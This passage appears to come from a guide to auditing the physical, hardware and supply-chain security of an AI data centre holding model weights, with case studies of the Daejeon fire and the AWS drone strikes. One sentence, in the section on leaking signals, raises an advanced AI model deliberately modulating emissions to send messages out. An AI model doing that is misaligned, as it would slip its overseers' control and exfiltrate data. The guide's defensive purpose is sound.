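A certifier, a customer's assessor and an export inspector look for different things but work in much the same order. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of ISO 19011, sets out that order, and the final edition from ISO (2026) keeps the same main steps. The table applies these steps to the example site. The auditor-days are a rough estimate for the full scope statement, which includes the cooling plant and the management network.

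| Step | At the example site | Auditor-days |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the auditors | Operator, tenant and model owner agree on one team | – |
| Agree access and secrecy | Each party, including the landlord, signs the plan | 2 |
| Review documents | Policies, network diagrams, supplier contracts, earlier audit reports | 3 |
| Interview | Administrators, guards, the landlord's engineers | 3 |
| Observe | A shift handover, a server repair, a delivery | 2 |
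| Test | Automated checks, a spare rack, one maintenance window | 9 |
| Grade and report | Findings with evidence, grades and deadlines | 3 |
| Repair | Operator and landlord fix the faults | – |
| Retest | The auditors repeat the tests that failed | 3 |

At an assumed $2,000 a day, these 25 days would cost $50,000. The site's accelerators earn that in two and a half hours.

### Choosing the auditors

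ISO recommends that auditors be independent of the activity they examine wherever practicable, but accepts that a small organisation may not be able to achieve this with its own staff. An operator with 40 employees should therefore use outside auditors for any audit that customers will rely on. It should also exclude any firm that designed the network or sells the monitoring software, since that firm would be assessing its own work.

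Under ISO's guidance, an auditor doesn't need every skill the audit requires, as long as the team has them all. The team for the example site needs someone who understands management systems, someone who has worked on accelerator networks and firmware, and someone who knows cooling controls. A large audit firm may have all three, but the commissioner should ask which of them will come to the site. It also helps to ask candidates how they would find out whether the public service can reach the training tenant's data. Someone who talks only about the firewall probably hasn't worked on a cluster.

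### How certifiers decide the number of days

A company seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification has limited say over how long its audit takes. ISO/IEC (2024) made the rules on audit time a compulsory part of ISO/IEC 27006-1, the standard that certification bodies must follow. Certifiers start by counting the people who do work under the organisation's control, then look up the number of audit days in a table. IT Governance's *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs* reproduces the table from the 2015 edition, with minimums at 70 per cent of the standard time.

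| People | Minimum days | Standard days for the initial audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 16–25 | 4.9 | 7 |
| 26–45 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 46–65 | 7 | 10 |
| 126–175 | 9.1 | 13 |
| 876–1,175 | 12.9 | 18.5 |

The values seem unchanged in the current edition. An example in European Accreditation's *Question 48.5* (2024) gives 10 days for 50 people and 13 days for 150, as in the older table.

The example operator's 40 people would therefore require about 8.5 days of auditing. Contractors can lengthen the audit, because the current edition counts people whether or not they belong to the organisation, according to usd AG's *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2025). Ten contract security staff within the scope would bring the total to 50 people and 10 days. European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) lets a certifier shorten the audit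 by counting people who do the same job as the square root of their number, provided the work is simple and has little effect on security. If 25 of the 40 only watched alarms and called an engineer, they would count as five, and the audit would take 7 days. Administrators should not qualify for this reduction, because one of them could copy a model.

Later audits are shorter. Schellman, a certification firm, says the yearly surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit and recertification about two-thirds as long, or roughly three and six days in this case.

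Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many people must know and follow the rules, but a poor guide to how much equipment there is to examine. An estate agency with 40 staff would start from the same 8.5 days as the example site, where the auditor would have to cover about $35 million worth of accelerators per day. Even if the auditor worked eight-hour days and spent all that time on the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001's annex, each control would get only 44 minutes. If AI agents took over the work of 15 employees, the table would give the site a shorter audit, even though each agent with administrator rights would add to what the auditor has to check.

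Certifiers can adjust the audit time for complexity within limits, and European Accreditation says they must allow enough for an effective audit. A commissioner can ask for the calculation and argue for more days, or buy technical testing separately. It should also read the audit plan, because two auditors who spend a day questioning the same people normally count as one auditor-day, according to European Accreditation's *Question 50.3 ISO/IEC 17021-1 cl. 9.1.4* (2025). It should ask how many days the auditors will spend on site, because they cannot test a plant-room door over a video link. The old rules limited remote work to 30 per cent of the on-site time, but TÜV NORD notes that the new edition removed the limit.

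### Agreeing access and secrecy

The operator cannot authorise an attack on systems that belong to someone else. At the example site, the landlord has to approve tests of the cooling controls, and the tenant has to approve any attempt to reach its checkpoints. Without written permission, the testers may be committing a crime. The plan should name the systems, dates, accounts and people. If the landlord refuses, the auditors should propose an alternative before they start.

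An auditor's notes could help an attacker break into the site. ISO asks auditors to get permission before they copy documents or take screenshots, and to agree how long they will keep the material. For an SL3 site, it seems sensible to go further and keep all notes on encrypted laptops that the operator supplies and that never leave the building. Auditors don't need to see the real weights, because they can use a dummy file with the same access settings to test whether an unauthorised person can copy a checkpoint.

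### From written policy to the auditor's own test

Two supercomputing centres' descriptions of their certification audits show what a normal one involves. HLRS (2023), the national centre in Stuttgart, reported that TÜV NORD CERT reviewed its documents, visited the site and examined its security processes. The audit covered the supply of computing time and the processes that support it. HLRS does not mention the auditors attempting a break-in, and certification audits do not normally include one.

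At Edinburgh's centre, one auditor held 19 sessions over two weeks, covering quality management, business continuity and information security (EPCC, 2025). The quality and continuity parts were full recertifications, but information security had a lighter surveillance audit, so it may have taken up six or fewer of the sessions. In each session, the staff responsible for a subject presented evidence that they met the standard and had improved since the previous audit. The evidence included records of vulnerability monitoring, continuity tests, and how the centre handles staff who join or leave. The certification body checked the auditor's report before renewing the certificates.

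This is a real examination, and EPCC's staff clearly found it exhausting. Its weakness is that the people being examined supply the evidence. An auditor can correct for this by choosing the cases, for example by picking names from the full list of leavers instead of accepting three well-documented ones from the personnel department.

*AS 1105*, a financial auditing standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of US-listed companies, has rules on evidence that carry over well to security audits. Under the standard, evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and asking staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works. More evidence of the same poor kind does not help. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American accounting body, adds that a signature on a review provides "little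 or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective.

These rules suggest a rough ranking. The example is a rule that the operator closes leavers' accounts within a day.

| Evidence, weakest first | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The rule is in the staff handbook | Nobody follows it |
| Interview | The administrator describes the procedure | The description is of what should happen |
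| Record supplied by the operator | Signed checklists for three leavers | The operator chose the three, or someone signed without looking |
| Observation | The auditor watches an administrator close an account | People take more care when someone is watching |
| Record the auditor extracts | The auditor compares the payroll's list of leavers with all live accounts | One system may be missing from the comparison |
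| Test the auditor performs | The auditor tries to log in with a leaver's account | The test covers that account on that day |

The ranking is not strict. A login test is the best evidence of whether an account works today, but it can't show whether the operator closed accounts on time last spring. Logs that an administrator could not have edited can show this. For an important control, the auditor should use both.

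### How many devices to check

Suppose that someone has altered the firmware on 10 of the example site's 10,000 accelerators, and an auditor checks 100 chosen at random. The hypergeometric formula gives the chance that the sample contains none of the altered ones:

P(none) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

N is the number of devices, K the number altered and n the number checked. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The auditor finds nothing only if all 10 altered devices are among the 9,900 unchecked ones, so the chance is 9,900/10,000 × 9,899/9,999 × … × 9,891/9,991, with ten fractions in all. The product is about 0.904, so the auditor has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one altered accelerator.

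For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, the product has to fall to 0.05. Each fraction is close to 1 − n/10,000, so the auditor solves (1 − n/10,000)¹⁰ = 0.05 and gets a sample size of about 2,590. A sample of 1,000 would miss all ten about a third of the time.

Sampling works much better for common faults. If 500 accelerators lacked a patch, a sample of about 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 100 random checks find nothing, an auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 300 accelerators are altered.

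The auditor must also sample individual accelerators at random, rather than whole servers. Opening 13 servers would cover 104 accelerators, but if the intruder altered 10 accelerators in just two servers, the chance of opening either one would be about 2 per cent.

Auditors often choose devices by judgement instead, for example by taking those that came back from repair. This is a good way to look for problems, but ISO notes that it allows no statistical estimate of the uncertainty, and PCAOB does not let auditors project such results to the devices they left out. The example auditor could check every repaired accelerator and a random sample of the rest.

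The PCAOB suggests examining every item when the items are few and valuable, when no alternative adequately addresses a significant risk, or when an automated procedure can cover them all. The last case can apply to firmware. If a script takes one second to read the version and fingerprint of each accelerator's firmware, it can cover all 10,000 accelerators in under three hours, and the auditor doesn't need to plan a sample of 2,590. But altered firmware may report a false version, so the auditor still needs to check a smaller sample by an independent method.

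A full check also requires a complete inventory, because auditors cannot check or sample anything that is not listed. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors should compare a company's inventory of models with its training logs before drawing a sample. For accelerators, they can compare purchase records with the devices that appear in the scheduler and on the management network.

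### Testing a live cluster safely

A careless test can cause the kind of damage the audit is meant to prevent. For example, a heavy network scan can crash BMCs and cooling controllers. ISO asks audit planners to consider the risks the audit creates, and tells auditors not to touch equipment without explicit permission, even if they are qualified to use it.

While the live cluster is doing normal work, auditors should do little more than read its settings, logs and firmware versions, using a read-only account with a limit on queries per second. They should run riskier tests on a spare rack that has the same hardware and settings but no cable to the live networks. There they can try to install unsigned firmware, send malformed traffic and break out of a tenant's workload. A rack of eight servers holds 64 accelerators, so a day of testing costs about $3,100 in lost computing time. The results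 apply to the rest of the site only if the settings match, which the read-only checks can confirm.

Some tests make sense only on the real system, such as switching to backup power or trying to cross from the public service into the training network. The team should run these during a maintenance window, preferably one already planned for patching. The operator saves a checkpoint first and has engineers standing by. Pausing all the accelerators for two hours costs $40,000, so the team should rehearse on the spare rack. If the public service has to keep running, the window should fall in its quietest hours.

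Everyone should agree beforehand when to stop. At the example site, the testers could stop if:

- any server outside the agreed group stops responding;
- more than 1 per cent of requests to the public service fail;
- the hall warms by more than 2°C;
- a tester reaches real weights or users' questions, which they report without copying.

One person on each side needs the authority to stop the test and a phone that works if the network fails. Both should also know which addresses the testers will use and when they will be working. Otherwise the operator's staff might dismiss a real intruder as part of the test.

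### Grading, repairing and retesting

ISO lets auditors grade findings in numbers or words if they define the criteria. For security, the most useful criteria are how much harm an attack would do and how easily the assumed attacker could carry it out. Here are three invented findings from the example site.

| Finding | Consequence | Ease of attack | Grade and deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
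| A former contractor's remote account still reaches the management network | High: control of every server | High: anyone with the old password could use it from anywhere | Critical; same day | Try the account, then compare all remote accounts with current staff and contractors |
| Someone with a laboratory probe could read weights from an opened server | High: theft of a model | Low: needs entry to the hall, time alone and specialist equipment | Major; 90 days | Open a rack without warning and time the guards' response |
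| The visitor log often lacks departure times | Low by itself | High: a visitor need only forget | Minor; six months | Compare a month of the log with badge records |

Auditors should report the problem with the contractor's account before the final report, because ISO expects them to report any immediate and significant risk without delay. The operator can't redesign its accelerators to resist a probe, so it should fit locks and alarms to the racks. The missing departure times in the visitor log are more than a clerical matter, because without them nobody could tell who was in the hall when someone opened a server. Auditors should therefore check whether several findings would help the same attack, and raise the grade if they would.

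Certification auditors usually grade a nonconformity as "major" or "minor" by how badly the management system has broken down, so they might grade a missed internal audit as major and a single forgotten account as minor. A customer who reads "no major nonconformities" should ask to see the minor ones.

Because AI keeps making attacks easier, the operator should also regrade old findings that it has not yet repaired.

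ISO asks for someone to verify that the operator has completed the repair and that it works, but allows this to wait for a later audit. With yearly audits, a fault could remain for twelve months after its ticket is marked "closed". The commissioner can avoid this by including the retest in the original contract, with a date for each grade of finding. The retest should also check whether the operator has fixed the cause. In the case of the contractor's account, this means comparing the full lists to see whether the operator has fixed the process that missed it, as well as closing the account.

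### Common failures

Even an audit with a good scope statement can end up covering less than planned. For example, if the landlord's engineer falls ill, the auditors may skip the plant room and not mention it in the report. ISO's draft makes listing uncovered areas in the report optional, so the contract should require it. The Cloud Security Alliance has a similar concern about certificates, and tells auditors to confirm that earlier audits included the training environment.

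Staff can rehearse their answers because they know the audit dates and can often guess the questions, and rehearsed answers are hard to spot. ISO suggests opening an interview by asking people to describe their work, which is harder to script than a yes-or-no answer. The auditor can then ask to see the most recent real case, such as the last failed login that someone investigated, and put the same questions to the night shift. If two administrators give identical answers in the policy's wording, this probably shows only that both have read the policy.

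Even honest auditors have a reason to be lenient if they depend on the client for next year's fee. The operator may ask them to soften a grade or move a finding into an informal letter. To guard against this, auditors should let the operator correct facts but not grades, record any disagreement in the report, as ISO recommends, and send the report to the operator, the tenant and the model owner on the same day. At a shared site, the tenant and the model owner have the most to lose from a lenient audit, so they should also have a say in whether the same team returns.

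## Inspecting the site, the building, power and cooling

At the example site, the landlord runs most of what this part of the audit covers, so one of the landlord's engineers should walk round with the auditors. The auditors start outside the boundary and work inwards to the racks, as an intruder would. They then inspect the power and cooling plant, which an attacker may be able to reach without entering the site.

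### From the boundary to the rack

| Layer | What to look at | Record to ask for | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Flood risk, nearby fuel or chemical stores, places that overlook the plant | Site risk assessment; maps of power and fibre routes | Follow both power feeds outwards to see whether they meet |
| Fence and gate | Gaps, blind spots, how close an unchecked vehicle can get to walls and fuel tanks | Fence alarms and the response to each | Set off a sensor at night and time the guards |
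| Loading bay | Whether outer and inner doors can open together; where crates wait | Delivery notes matched to orders | Send a van that nobody has booked |
| Reception | Identity checks, escorts | Visitor log | Compare the log with video |
| Hall and cages | Gaps above the ceiling and under the raised floor | List of badges that open the hall | Tailgating; a revoked badge |
| Meet-me room and cable routes | Unlocked cabinets, unlabelled equipment | Carriers' access log, cable diagram | Trace a few cables from end to end |
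| Racks | Locks, open doors, devices that nobody recognises | Key register | Count the keys |

Landlords often advertise two independent power feeds or fibre routes. If both feeds come from one substation, or both fibres share a trench, a single accident can cut both. Maps from the utility and the carriers show these connections better than the landlord's brochure does.

Fuel tanks and outdoor chillers are often easier to reach than the accelerators, so the auditor should check whether the vehicle barriers protect them too. A drone can photograph the guards' routine or drop a small radio device on the roof. In many countries, private data centre operators are not allowed to jam or shoot down drones, so the auditor should check whether the guards notice one, whom they call, and whether anyone then searches the roof.

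The position of the first alarm can matter as much as the strength of the doors. Suppose an intruder needs one minute to climb the fence, two to cross the yard, four to break the outer door and three to break into the hall, and the guards take seven minutes to get there. With a working fence sensor, the guards have ten minutes and arrive in time. If someone has switched it off because foxes kept triggering it, the first alarm sounds when the outer door breaks, and the guards have only three minutes. The auditor should ask for a list of disabled sensors.

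In a tailgating test, a tester without a badge follows an employee through a door, preferably while carrying something heavy. Even if tailgating worked 26 per cent of the time, ten attempts would all fail in about one test in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten failures are weaker evidence of security than they may seem. Thirty failures would lower the upper limit on the success rate from 26 to about 10 per cent, but in a building where 40 people know each other, staff will hear about the test after the third attempt.

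To test whether revoked badges stop working, the operator gives the auditor a working badge and asks the landlord to cancel it. The auditor then tries it on every door it used to open. Some door controllers keep their own copy of the badge list so that they work when the network is down, and a controller that has stopped receiving updates will keep accepting old badges. Many doors also unlock when the fire alarm sounds, which an intruder could exploit, so the auditor can use a fire drill to check whether anyone watches the hall's exits.

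Comparing entry records with video is slow, but it can reveal unrecorded entries. If the video shows 14 people entering one morning and the records contain 12 badge readings and one visitor, somebody followed a colleague in. If the cameras overwrite their recordings after 30 days, auditors who visit once a year can check only the last month, so the operator should repeat the check between audits.

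Cages are the wire enclosures that separate customers in a shared hall. Some stop at the raised floor, so anyone who lifts a floor tile can reach under the wire. Carriers' engineers have reason to enter the meet-me room but not the hall, and the badge list shows whether they have access to both.

### Guards, cleaners, contractors and disks

In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, a trade association, more than half of the data-centre professionals named human threats from inside or outside as the biggest risk to their infrastructure (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026).

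Guards can often silence alarms and open doors remotely, so their control room needs as much scrutiny as an administrator's account. The auditor can read their written instructions, then ask a night guard what they would do if the fence and hall alarms sounded together. Cleaners usually work after everyone else has gone home. Moving cleaning to office hours costs little and means an employee is around. For contractors, the auditor can pick five names from last month's visitor log and ask for the order, the work plan and any licence the job requires.

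To check vetting, an auditor mostly needs dates rather than personal files, to see whether the employer confirmed the checks before the person's badge first opened the hall. RAND explains that American companies can't simply apply for government clearances for their staff, because a federal agency has to sponsor each applicant. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a disclosure form modelled on the government's, which employers would check against sources they may lawfully use. Employers would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest staff level, and people with more access would also have to report foreign contacts and travel.

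The SL5 rule that two people be in the room at all times would be too expensive for the example site. Requiring two people only for opening a rack or removing a disk costs much less. The auditor can check compliance by looking for rack openings when badge records show only one person in the hall. Two employees of the same small repair firm would satisfy the rule but could easily be colluding.

The operator should keep a record of each drive from delivery to destruction. If each of the 1,250 servers has eight drives and 1 per cent of drives fail each year, the site discards about 100 a year, and a single modern drive can hold a two-terabyte model. The auditor picks 20 serial numbers from the repair records and asks to see either the drive in a locked cabinet or a destruction certificate with the same number. Some suppliers want failed drives back under warranty, so the operator should negotiate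 the right to keep them. Erasing an encrypted drive's key makes its contents unreadable, provided the operator turned encryption on before storing anything. Watching a drive being destroyed is also useful, because a shredder designed for magnetic disks may leave a flash chip from a solid-state drive intact.

### The secure-room rules behind SL5

The SL5 standard takes most of its building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where US officials handle intelligence. The practical detail is in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). Thiergart and colleagues apply these rules to every area with network access to protected weights:

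- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier. Pipes and ducts must not leave gaps, and windows are allowed only where safety codes demand them.
- Every entrance has two interlocking doors and sensors that detect tailgating.
- Motion detectors cover the inside. Guards must respond within five minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or 15 if it is in approved locked containers.
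- Cables carrying traffic from the weight enclaves out of the area run through hardened, alarmed conduit.
- All equipment uses wired connections.

A server cannot run inside a locked safe, so the five-minute limit seems the right one for a computer hall. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether systems holding weights need their own racks, rooms or buildings, or how to separate power, cooling and fire protection that several secure areas share.

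An auditor can't see inside a finished wall, so on US government projects, specially trained technicians with security clearances watch the builders. Once inspected, everything destined for the room goes into secure storage, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", according to SAME, the Society of American Military Engineers. A company that wants this assurance has to arrange it before construction starts. The example operator can't do so because its rented hall is already built, but it could still add interlocking doors and ban wireless devices.

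### Leaking signals and when to shield them

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves that vary with the work it is doing, and someone with the right receiver can sometimes use them to infer what it is processing. The US government calls protection against this TEMPEST. The equipment's power use and noise also vary with its work. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists measuring fan power, listening to processors and sensing electromagnetic fields as examples of the wider family of "side-channel" attacks.

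Such leaks threaten encryption keys much more than weights. At 1,000 bits a second, a rate invented for illustration, an attacker would need about 500 years to recover a two-terabyte model but only a quarter of a second to recover a 256-bit key, which might unlock a stolen copy of the model. The servers that handle keys therefore deserve protection first. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out.

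SL5 racks for protected weights must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private site needs that much shielding. On government projects, a specialist official makes the final decision on which measures a facility needs (SAME, 2024), but a private company normally has nobody in that role.

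Shielding is probably worth buying when the assumed attacker is a state and outsiders can get close to equipment that handles valuable keys or weights, for instance from the next tenant's hall. A cheaper option is to move a key server from a shared wall to the middle of the hall, which weakens the signal that reaches the neighbours. The assumed attackers at the example site are SL3, so it can do without shielding. An operator that does install it should put a transmitter inside the closed rack, measure the signal outside, and repeat the test whenever someone drills a hole for a new cable.

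### Cooling, power and their controls

Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that people overlook cooling, fire-suppression and door systems, although an attacker who compromised them could shut down all the computers. Data-centre chillers have networked controllers, as do supermarket refrigeration systems. WilmerHale recounts that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, so the affected shops had to throw away stock.

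CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, has observed Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Washington links to China, working to keep its access to operational technology. NIST's draft for AI data centres does not cover these systems, so the auditor needs a separate list of checks for them.

| System | What to look at | Record to ask for | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling controllers | Default passwords; who can change a temperature setting | Log of changed settings | Change a setting on a spare unit and see whether anyone gets an alarm |
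| Power distribution | Whether anyone can open circuit breakers remotely | Wiring diagram, breaker settings | Compare the diagram with a few real circuits |
| Batteries | Type, age, distance from the servers | Maker's age limit, capacity tests | Discharge one group during a maintenance window |
| Generators | Fuel, cooling, height above flood level | Past runs under load | Run for several hours at full load |
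| Fire protection | Whether the system can put out the type of battery in use | Fire service's last inspection | Rehearse the first ten minutes with guards and firefighters |

A ten-minute generator test shows only that the engine starts. If the public service runs on 2,000 accelerators at 1.3 kilowatts each, diesel generators would burn roughly 700 litres an hour to power them, not counting cooling. A 10,000-litre tank would last about 14 hours, so the auditor should ask who would deliver more fuel in a regional emergency.

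Manufacturers of chillers and generators often maintain them over remote connections. The auditor should ask for a list of these, then open the control cabinets and look for any connections that are not on it, such as a mobile modem that bypasses the firewall. An engineer should switch each connection on for a particular job and off again afterwards, and every technician should have a personal account with a second identity check. WilmerHale also advises developers to find out who designs, updates and services the equipment and its software, and who ultimately owns each supplier. Lee describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German supplier of data-centre power equipment, in which the hackers reached account and banking data. The contract with each supplier should say how quickly it must report such a break-in.

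To test whether the cooling controls are separated from the office network, the auditor can try to open a cooling controller's login page from an ordinary office computer. The guide that CISA published with other US agencies recommends "zones and conduits", which means grouping equipment and permitting only listed connections between groups. Dashboards are a common weak point because they copy temperature readings to the office. A one-way link would deliver the readings without letting anyone send commands back.

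### How a small fault stops a large run

The example site's computing equipment turns 13 megawatts of electricity into heat. If a water loop holding 50,000 litres carries that heat away, and the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, the water warms by one degree Celsius every 16 seconds, or ten degrees in under three minutes. The accelerators slow down to prevent damage, then shut off. One slow server is enough to delay the whole run. If the halt destroys 40 minutes of work since the last checkpoint and restarting takes four hours, it costs about $93,000 at the earlier price of $2 per accelerator-hour.

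A saboteur might do more damage by being subtle. Raising the water temperature just enough to slow the accelerators by 5 per cent would add about three days to a 60-day run, cost $1.5 million, and perhaps never trigger an alarm. Auditors should compare the temperature settings with the approved values and look for unexplained falls in training speed.

Electrical load can also change too quickly. Accelerators draw full power while calculating and less while exchanging results, and they do this in step, so the whole hall's demand rises and falls. When a job crashes, the load might drop from 13 megawatts to 5 in about a second. The voltage can then jump, and protective equipment may disconnect the hall. If the hall is running on generators, the sudden drop in load makes the engines speed up, and they may shut down automatically. Operators can reduce the swings with batteries or software that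 changes the load gradually. The swings don't show up in one-minute averages, so the auditor should ask for readings taken at much shorter intervals during the last crash. A hostile tenant could write a job that causes such swings on purpose.

### Testing failover

Failover means switching to a backup supply, machine or site when the main one fails. Bloomberg Government found that operators have had few real opportunities to practise it.

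Recovery tests pass if they meet the example operator's targets of four hours for the public service and a checkpoint no more than an hour old for training. During a maintenance window, the team could cut mains power to one row of racks, then run the whole public service on batteries and generators for several hours. The team should test restoring the training run separately, on machines that hold no leftover copy of the data. Somebody who didn't write the recovery instructions should follow them, because the author will fill in missing steps from memory. Since the operator has only one hall, it also needs somewhere else to run the public service if the hall is lost. That backup site would hold the model owner's weights, so it must meet SL3 too.

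Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power cuts the power to its headquarters without warning to rehearse recovery, and aims to be running again within four hours. One of its officials told a government inquiry that such drills interrupt services, so they depend on the determination of whoever is in charge.

### The Daejeon fire, September 2025

The inquiry followed a fire at a data centre in Daejeon run by the National Information Resources Service, which hosts South Korean government systems. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor computer room when the batteries caught fire. The fire gutted the room, and all 709 systems in the centre stopped. Full recovery took 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

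The work was meant to improve safety. After a fire at a private data centre in 2022, the agency had recognised the danger of keeping lithium batteries beside servers and decided to move them to the basement. The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert* noted that the battery involved was past its recommended life of ten years, although it had reportedly passed an inspection.

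South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection published its findings in September 2026. The contractors had passed the work through a chain of illegal subcontracts to two firms not registered for electrical work, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). Those firms dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. The board presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire.

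An auditor visiting in August 2025 could have found much of this. One of the two contracted companies had missed every progress meeting since July. The agency knew that outside workers were coming but did not check who employed them, and it had not required work plans. The auditor could also have asked about the last fire inspection. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reported that the National Fire Agency had decided to inspect the centre five months before the fire, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone. The official could have protected the secrets just as well by having the inspectors escorted.

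The emergency plan was also weak. The agency's 2025 manual set no recovery times by priority, and 12 of the 58 most urgent systems took more than three weeks to restore. No system had a second live copy in another of the agency's centres. In March 2024, a tenant organisation had asked for a standby arrangement for its most important systems, but the agency refused to provide one until it had settled its policy. On the night of the fire, staff asked firefighters to limit their use of water, and power to the burning room stayed on for nearly three hours.

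An audit in spring 2025 would have found old batteries but no unlicensed firms, because the agency signed the contract in June and the illegal subcontracting began in July. An auditor also could not have made the fire easy to put out. Burning lithium batteries produce their own oxygen, and the centre's gas system had no effect, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. The useful precaution was to keep the batteries away from the servers, but moving them was dangerous. An auditor who recommends a risky repair should therefore ask to review the plan for it.

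Money was another obstacle. The government plans to spend about 306 billion won on standby arrangements for 134 systems in 2026. That is less than the estimated cost of the fire, which was 351 billion won including social costs. The agency's own estimate of the fire's cost had been 60 billion won.

Daejeon was fairly typical of Korean public sites. In June 2025, 69.5 per cent of the facilities running the government's two most important classes of system had no separate battery room. Rules in force since February 2026 require fire-resistant walls between batteries and computers. Public bodies with standby systems must also run a realistic recovery drill at least once a year.

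### The drone strikes on Amazon, March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, separate data centres that can back each other up. At about 16:30 local time on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, objects struck one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to AWS statements in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). The Stack reported that the fire service shut off the mains power and the generators. By the next day a second zone had lost power.

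AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to AWS's account, quoted in Fortune (2026). Nation Thailand reports that the third UAE zone kept working, but that some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the other two.

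Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It could not restore data held only in Bahrain either. AWS said the damage there spanned several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand (InfoQ, 2026, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*).

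Inspecting fences and doors would not have stopped the drones, and a private company can do very little to protect a building from military attack. An audit could still have helped the customers by listing the data that existed in only one zone or region and showing which services in the third zone would fail without the others. Auditors could also have questioned the assumption that zones in the same country fail separately, which is reasonable for a fire or a power cut but not for a war. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* concludes that standard recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once.

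Customers also had little time to react. On 2 March, when two zones were already down, AWS told them to move important data out of the region. Copying one petabyte over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours at full speed. A model owner can avoid that rush by regularly sending a checkpoint to another country. That copy could also be stolen, so the owner should encrypt it before sending it and store the key away from both sites.

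## Checking hardware, firmware and the management network

Guards and locked racks protect a server only while it is in the hall. Before it arrives, it passes through factories, warehouses and lorries, and failed parts are often sent back the same way. IAPS lists tampering before installation among the neglected kinds of attack, and includes tampering with cables, cooling and power equipment as well as computers. The auditor needs to find out where the equipment has been, and then what software it runs beneath the operating system.

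### From the factory to disposal

| Stage | Record | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Contract, order, manufacturer's list of authorised sellers | Confirm the seller with the manufacturer |
| Transport | Seal numbers, carrier's handover times | Compare the seals; ask about unexplained stops |
| Acceptance | Serial numbers on delivery, test results | Match the numbers to the manufacturer's shipping list; test before connecting to a live network |
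| Installation | Asset list with rack position and firmware version | Trace some devices from the list to the hall, and others from the hall to the list |
| Repair | Ticket with the old and new serial numbers and the technician's name | Follow both parts |
| Return or disposal | Receipt, record of erasure | Look for passwords and keys on equipment awaiting collection |

Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, and attribute this to intense demand. Shortages also tempt buyers to try unfamiliar sellers. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. The example operator should put its security requirements in the purchase contract and make the supplier pass them on to subcontractors, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend. The contract should also commit the supplier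 to providing firmware fixes for as long as the operator expects to keep the equipment.

The supplier can seal each crate and send the seal numbers separately. A broken seal is a good reason to open the crate and inspect the hardware, but a matching seal is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the crate, because a capable attacker can copy one. NIST's catalogue also lists a change of packaging, factory or seller as grounds for inspection. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues suggest X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. At an SL3 site, it is more proportionate to open a few servers and compare the boards with the manufacturer's photographs.

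Besides checking whether an accelerator rejects unsigned firmware, the delivery tests that the example operator borrows from the SL5 standard should check whether the server can read memory that the accelerator should protect, and whether the accelerator can prove what firmware it is running. The operator can run these tests on a test bench with no connection to the data hall. They would not reveal a back door built into the chip during manufacture.

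Matching serial numbers is tedious, but it finds problems. Suppose delivery notes show that 10,200 accelerators have reached the example site, but the auditor finds 10,000 in the servers, 120 in the spares store and return receipts for 72. Eight are missing, as many as one server contains. A device in the hall with no delivery note may be an undocumented warranty replacement, a counterfeit or something an intruder installed. If two devices have the same number, at least one label is false. Where a chip has a cryptographic identity from the factory, the auditor should check that too, because it is harder to copy than a label.

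Repairs make hardware inventory records less reliable more than anything else does. If 5 per cent of a site's 10,000 accelerators fail each year, technicians replace about ten a week, often in a hurry so that a training run can resume. Each replacement needs the same acceptance tests as the original. The auditor can pick 20 repair tickets and check where the old and new parts are now.

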